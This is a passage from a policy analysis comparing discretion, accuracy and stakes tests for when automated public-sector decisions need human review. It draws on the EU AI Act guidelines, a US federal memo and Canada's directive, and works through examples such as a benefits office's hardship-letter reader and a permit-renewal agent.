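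The European Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reasons given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include late technical standards and late national enforcement arrangements. The draft gives older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

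American federal agencies have a similar rule with a different loophole. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, training and a chance to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that several tools presumed high-impact under the memo were not, saying it didn't fully rely on their outputs.

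Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, disputes this. One example is a surveillance tower that detects people, vehicles and animals near the border, works out whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" agents when it spots something it has learned to recognise. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

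DHS has a point if the question is discretion, since whether a shape is a person or a cow has one right answer. But the memo's test is about influence and effects, and on those Froude, an analyst at Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, has the stronger argument. An agent can check an alert by looking at the image, but when the tower doesn't flag something, the agent has nothing to check. Froude also argues that nobody can unsee an AI output, so it always influences what its reader does next. That claim is too broad for this memo, because an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. A measurement like the one with opposite recommendations would be more useful than either side's description of how agents use their tools.

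### Splitting one judgment into routine steps

Now suppose the benefits office replaces its letter reader with a chain of smaller programs.

| Step | What happens | What the office calls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A language model copies the debt and the claimant's spare monthly income from the letter | Data entry |
| 2 | A language model labels the claimant's caring duties "full-time", "occasional" or "none" | Sorting |
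| 3 | A script divides the debt by the spare income | Arithmetic |
| 4 | A script gives 2 points if repayment would take over five years and 2 for full-time care, and takes off 1 for ignored reminders | Applying a table |
| 5 | A script writes off the debt if the total is at least 3 | Applying a rule |

The carer owes 1,800 euros and can spare 20 euros a month, so repayment would take 90 months, which gives her 2 points. She loses 1 for ignoring the reminders. Her letter says she looks after her father "most days". If step 2 labels this "full-time", she has 3 points and the office writes off the debt, but if it labels this "occasional", she has 1 point and has to pay. The outcome depends on a label nobody defined, even though none of the programs decides what counts as serious hardship.

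Dividing up a decision isn't always evasion. If the body with power over hardship cases adopted the points table openly, it exercised its discretion in advance, and people can challenge the table. Step 2 is different because the table doesn't determine the label. Adding people may not help. Five clerks could each approve one step without reading the whole letter, so no person would have judged whether the carer faced hardship.

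The solution is to test the whole chain. A competent clerk given the letter and all the instructions could choose either label, and so reach either result. The chain therefore involves discretion, even though four of its five steps leave none. Finland's law lets software finish a decision after an official has handled the part that needs consideration. Under a law like this, the official's part would have to include the label and enough of the letter to judge whether the label is right.

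The European Commission's draft on the AI Act treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence an individual decision, even if some would be exempt on their own. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. Genuinely separate functions, such as filing letters in folders that don't affect the result, can stay exempt.

The parts may come from different suppliers, none of which intended to judge hardship. The European Commission notes that an organisation can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An office that bought a general sorting tool and used it for step 2 could therefore become responsible for the chain. The SCHUFA judgment dealt with a similar division, in which one company calculated the score and another refused the loan.

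### Are quality and stakes tests harder to evade?

Operators can also evade a careless quality test by splitting a system into steps. Suppose a law requires human review of any system that is less than 95 percent accurate, and an operator splits one into five steps that are each right 98 percent of the time. Each step passes, but if the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). The regulator would have to score final decisions to detect this.

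An operator can also choose easy test cases, report an average that hides a high error rate among casual workers, or count silence as agreement, as could have happened with Robodebt's records. These tricks are easier to defeat than a nominal review, provided an outsider controls the test. A regulator could keep 500 payslips that no supplier had seen, run the payslip reader on them and compare its fees with the correct ones, regardless of how the supplier described the product.

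A quality test works much less well for the hardship letters, because an operator could choose a panel that already agrees with its model to label the open cases. The test is therefore easier to evade where decisions are discretionary than where the rules determine the answer.

Operators have the same incentive to avoid a test based on stakes. If the law required review of decisions worth more than 500 euros, the office could collect the carer's debt through eighteen separate decisions of 100 euros. The AI Act's high-risk category and the American memo's high-impact category are largely stakes tests, and the arguments about exemptions and a "principal basis" arose under them. A legislature can limit such arguments by listing the covered decisions itself, as the AI Act partly does, and by counting the combined effect of separate decisions on each person.

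A task-based discretion test is somewhat harder to avoid because the operator can't rewrite the statute that defines the task. But under a rule like Germany's, which doesn't cover software that only prepares a decision for an official, the office could still avoid the test by keeping the letter reader and having caseworkers approve each of its recommendations in 30 seconds.

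## How would discretion work alongside stakes and quality?

Canada's federal government combines a discretion test with a stakes test. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, discretion helps determine whether the rules apply to a system, and the harm the system could do determines how strict the rules are.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The directive applies when a system assists or replaces human "judgment, discretion or critical thought" in making a decision that could affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so a Canadian benefits office couldn't avoid it by having caseworkers approve each recommendation in 30 seconds.

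The directive exempts software that calculates costs from published prices and formulas, as well as software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The fee calculator would therefore be exempt. But the directive does cover simple software if officials used their own judgment to develop its rules. It would probably have covered Robodebt, because the officials who decided to divide annual income by 26 did not get that rule from the statute.

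Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department changes them significantly. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's immigration department has used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files for officers. The department says that Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions. Neither point would exempt a newer tool, because tools that summarize files for officers are covered. Chinook might still be exempt because of its age.

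### Canada's four levels

A department measures the stakes with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. The last two columns of this table follow the directive's April 2023 text.

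| Level | Score | Likely effects | Can the system decide alone? | Who approves the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person must take the final decision | The head of the department |
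| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | No, a person must take the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Outside experts must review any system at level II or above, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

The Secretariat updated the directive in 2025, according to the *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body. A draft of the changes, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV. It also proposed that people be able to override systems at every level, and that departments record these overrides and test systems for accuracy as well as bias. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the human final decision as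 a requirement, though it cites the 2023 text.

Stakes determine only part of the score. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the decision's effects. A department also gets 15 percent off its risk score if its safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points. Suppose the letter reader scores 90 points, or 53 percent, which puts it at level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and it drops to level II. The office could then let it decide alone, although the claimants and their debts are the same. The safeguards include consultations, audit trails and privacy measures, so the office could get this reduction without showing that the letter reader makes few mistakes.

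Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question they record an unknown risk as a low one.

The questionnaire can also miss some harms. The immigration department rated its system for sorting visitor visa applications at level II, and officers make all refusals. But an applicant in the slow queue could miss a sister's wedding even if no officer refuses the visa. Das and colleagues compared the official assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit and concluded that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the effects of waiting and uncertainty.

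### Letting AI use some discretion

Covilla would also set conditions according to the effect on the person, but separately for each step of a discretionary power. In the fruit-seller example, the health authority can't visit every shop, so it has to choose which to inspect. Covilla would let a model make that choice alone because an inspection doesn't affect the owner's rights. A person would have to choose the penalty, because a fine does affect them.

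Covilla would also limit full automation to technical judgments and keep it away from decisions that could undermine important policy goals. In public procurement, a model could help draft the criteria for comparing bids, but people would decide what to buy and how much to spend. People would also decide all appeals. The European Parliament proposed a similar rule on appeals for the AI Act, but the final Act left it out.

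Courts would review a system more closely the more discretion it had, so a model that approves loans would get more scrutiny than one that issues parking fines. They would also be stricter with off-the-shelf software than with software built for the agency using it. That seems sensible for language models, whose developers probably never considered the agency's statute.

The weakest part of the proposal is the assumption that selecting someone for inspection is harmless. By the same reasoning, the benefits office could select people to investigate by fraud score alone, even though an investigation might delay a payment that a family needs for rent. Canada's scope guide fits the fraud score better because it treats the decision to investigate someone's conduct as one that can affect their rights or interests.

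### Autonomy is not discretion

Several schemes for AI agents grade oversight by autonomy instead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

1. **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over.
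3. **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver:** the agent asks only for permission in specified risky situations.
5. **Observer:** the user can only monitor the agent.

Developers can choose any of these levels for the same model with the same tools. In one of the paper's examples, an agent researches how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 2, the user can edit the agent's plan and analyse some of the data themselves. At level 3, the user can ask for changes but may not be able to take over the work.

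Autonomy concerns how much a person takes part, while discretion concerns how much the rules leave open. A fee calculator that runs unsupervised overnight has the highest autonomy and no discretion. A letter reader that makes a recommendation only when a caseworker asks has very little autonomy, but it must still judge what counts as serious hardship.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. If autonomy alone decided how strict controls should be, the calculator would get stricter controls than the letter reader. Autonomy levels are more useful for describing oversight once another test has decided how much is needed. For example, the town could act as an observer for the 950 permit renewals with matching addresses and as an approver for the 50 with conflicting ones.

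### Six systems under four tests

To compare the tests, suppose that each one, when met, requires a person to review every result before it takes effect. The quality test is met if more than 4 percent of results are wrong, and the stakes test is met if one wrong result could cost someone over 1,000 euros or seriously harm their health. The error rates are invented. The credit score comes from the bank's simple formula, and the scan model only reports whether it detects a tumour.

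| System | Task-based discretion test | System-based discretion test | Quality test | Stakes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee calculator | No review | No review | Review (5% wrong) | No review |
| Averaging formula for welfare debts | Review only if finding facts counts as discretion | No review | Review, if someone measures the errors | Review |
| Learned credit score | Review | No review | Review (8% wrong) | Review |
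| Language model reading hardship letters | Review | Review | No review (3% wrong) | Review |
| Permit-renewal agent | Review only if finding facts counts | Review where records conflict | No review (3% wrong) | No review |
| Model reading medical scans | Review only if finding facts counts | Review only if finding facts counts | No review (2% wrong) | Review |

Only the quality test flags the fee calculator, because its rules leave no latitude and each affected household loses just 40 euros a month. But if 10,000 households pay these fees, 500 of them lose a total of 20,000 euros a month. Reviewing every fee would still be a poor remedy, because a caseworker using the same outdated table would approve the wrong fees. Someone who checked the table itself once a year would find the problem.

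For the **averaging formula**, the discretion and quality tests have the same gaps as they had with Robodebt. Only the stakes test is sure to require oversight before the first letter goes out, because the size of the debts alone justifies it.

The two discretion tests give different answers for the **credit score** because the law lets the bank choose its borrowers, but the bank's formula allows only one result for each applicant. A reviewer would just repeat the arithmetic unless they were allowed to depart from the formula. The quality test requires review because 8 percent of borrowers don't repay, but the bank can't tell how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

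Only the quality test exempts the letter reader from review, because the 3 percent error rate doesn't count the letters with no answer key. The discretion tests require review because of those letters, and the stakes test requires it because a wrong decision could cost the carer 1,800 euros.

The permit agent's average error rate is misleading because all the errors are among applications with conflicting addresses, where the agent gets 60 percent wrong. A quality test applied to that group would require review, as the system-based test does. The stakes test would not require it, because a 40-euro parking fine is too small. The result of the task-based test depends on whether the task includes finding out where the applicant lives.

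The scan model is accurate enough to pass the quality test, but the stakes test requires review because a missed tumour can kill. If finding facts involves no discretion, both discretion tests exempt the model from review, no matter how much expertise it takes to read the scan.

Review could still make the scan results worse. Suppose the model misreads 200 of 10,000 scans. If a radiologist corrects 120 of these mistakes but changes 150 correct readings to wrong ones, 230 patients get a wrong result. The hospital should find out whether this happens before it relies on the review.

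### Discretion as the gate, stakes as the burden

There is a strong practical case for considering discretion first and stakes second, as Canada does. Agencies can automate thousands of routine calculations without extra paperwork and concentrate on decisions that require judgment. They can also tell whether the rules apply before they have any data on errors. Considering the stakes next limits the burden on systems whose choices have little effect.

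The approach still means a lot of work for agencies, which need to get legal advice on what counts as judgment, answer 106 questions and, from level II up, bring in outside reviewers. At level II, the office could let the model decide hardship letters, but at level III caseworkers would have to decide every one, which takes 250 hours a week. Since a few points can determine the level, the office has an incentive to dispute its score. Suppliers of proprietary software must let the government test it and have outsiders audit it.

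Agencies may also not know what counts as good enough. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people putting it into practice wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

This approach works badly for the fee calculator. The calculator involves no discretion, so nobody assesses the stakes, and the directive doesn't require the office to test it. A legislature could fix this by requiring basic tests of every system, as Finland does.

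### Stakes as the gate, discretion as the kind of oversight

A legislature could instead ask first how much harm a system could do. If the harm could be serious, it would ask whether the problem is likely to be an error or a questionable choice. For errors, it would require testing and regular sampling. For choices, it would require reasons and an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

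The best argument for this approach is that it gives people the protection most likely to help them. A hospital could compare the scan model's readings with later biopsies, which would help patients more than a letter explaining how the model weighed the pixels. Testing can't settle whether the office should have written off the carer's debt, but an official who hears her appeal can reconsider the decision. Some systems need both kinds of oversight. The bank can test whether its credit score predicts repayment, but an applicant may still want to know why one missed payment lowered their score by 50 points.

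Agencies would have to separate errors from choices, which took three readers 500 hours in total for the 1,000 letters in the earlier audit. They would also need staff for appeals. If 5 percent of the 1,000 weekly claimants appealed and each appeal took an hour, the office would need 50 hours a week instead of the 250 needed to read every letter. Firms would have to pay for test cases with known outcomes, which can be expensive in medicine.

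The permit agent would escape oversight because a parking fine is a small harm. A stakes gate can also miss agents if it is based on intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems.

### Lighter review after a good record

Under a third approach, the agency has a person review every result at first, then only a sample once the system has a good record. Utah's planned second phase for prescription renewals works roughly like this. Canada's 15 percent deduction is similar, except that it rewards safeguards instead of results.

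This approach gives developers a reason to improve their systems. If a hospital has to pay radiologists to review every scan forever, it saves nothing on review by buying a more accurate model. Agencies also collect evidence while people are still there to catch mistakes, so they don't have to guess at the start how reliable a system will be.

Collecting enough evidence can take a long time. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a useful approximation:

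- highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an error

An agency would need about 300 cases without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1 percent. It would need a separate record for each group that might have a higher error rate, such as casual workers. It should also return to full review after a major update, so a firm that often replaces its model might never qualify for lighter review.

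The approach works badly for the letter reader, because its record would consist mostly of caseworkers agreeing with it. Suppose they agree with 85 percent of its recommendations in the first month and 99 percent by the sixth, but only because they are tired and have stopped reading the letters closely. The office would then reduce human review because of the higher agreement rate.
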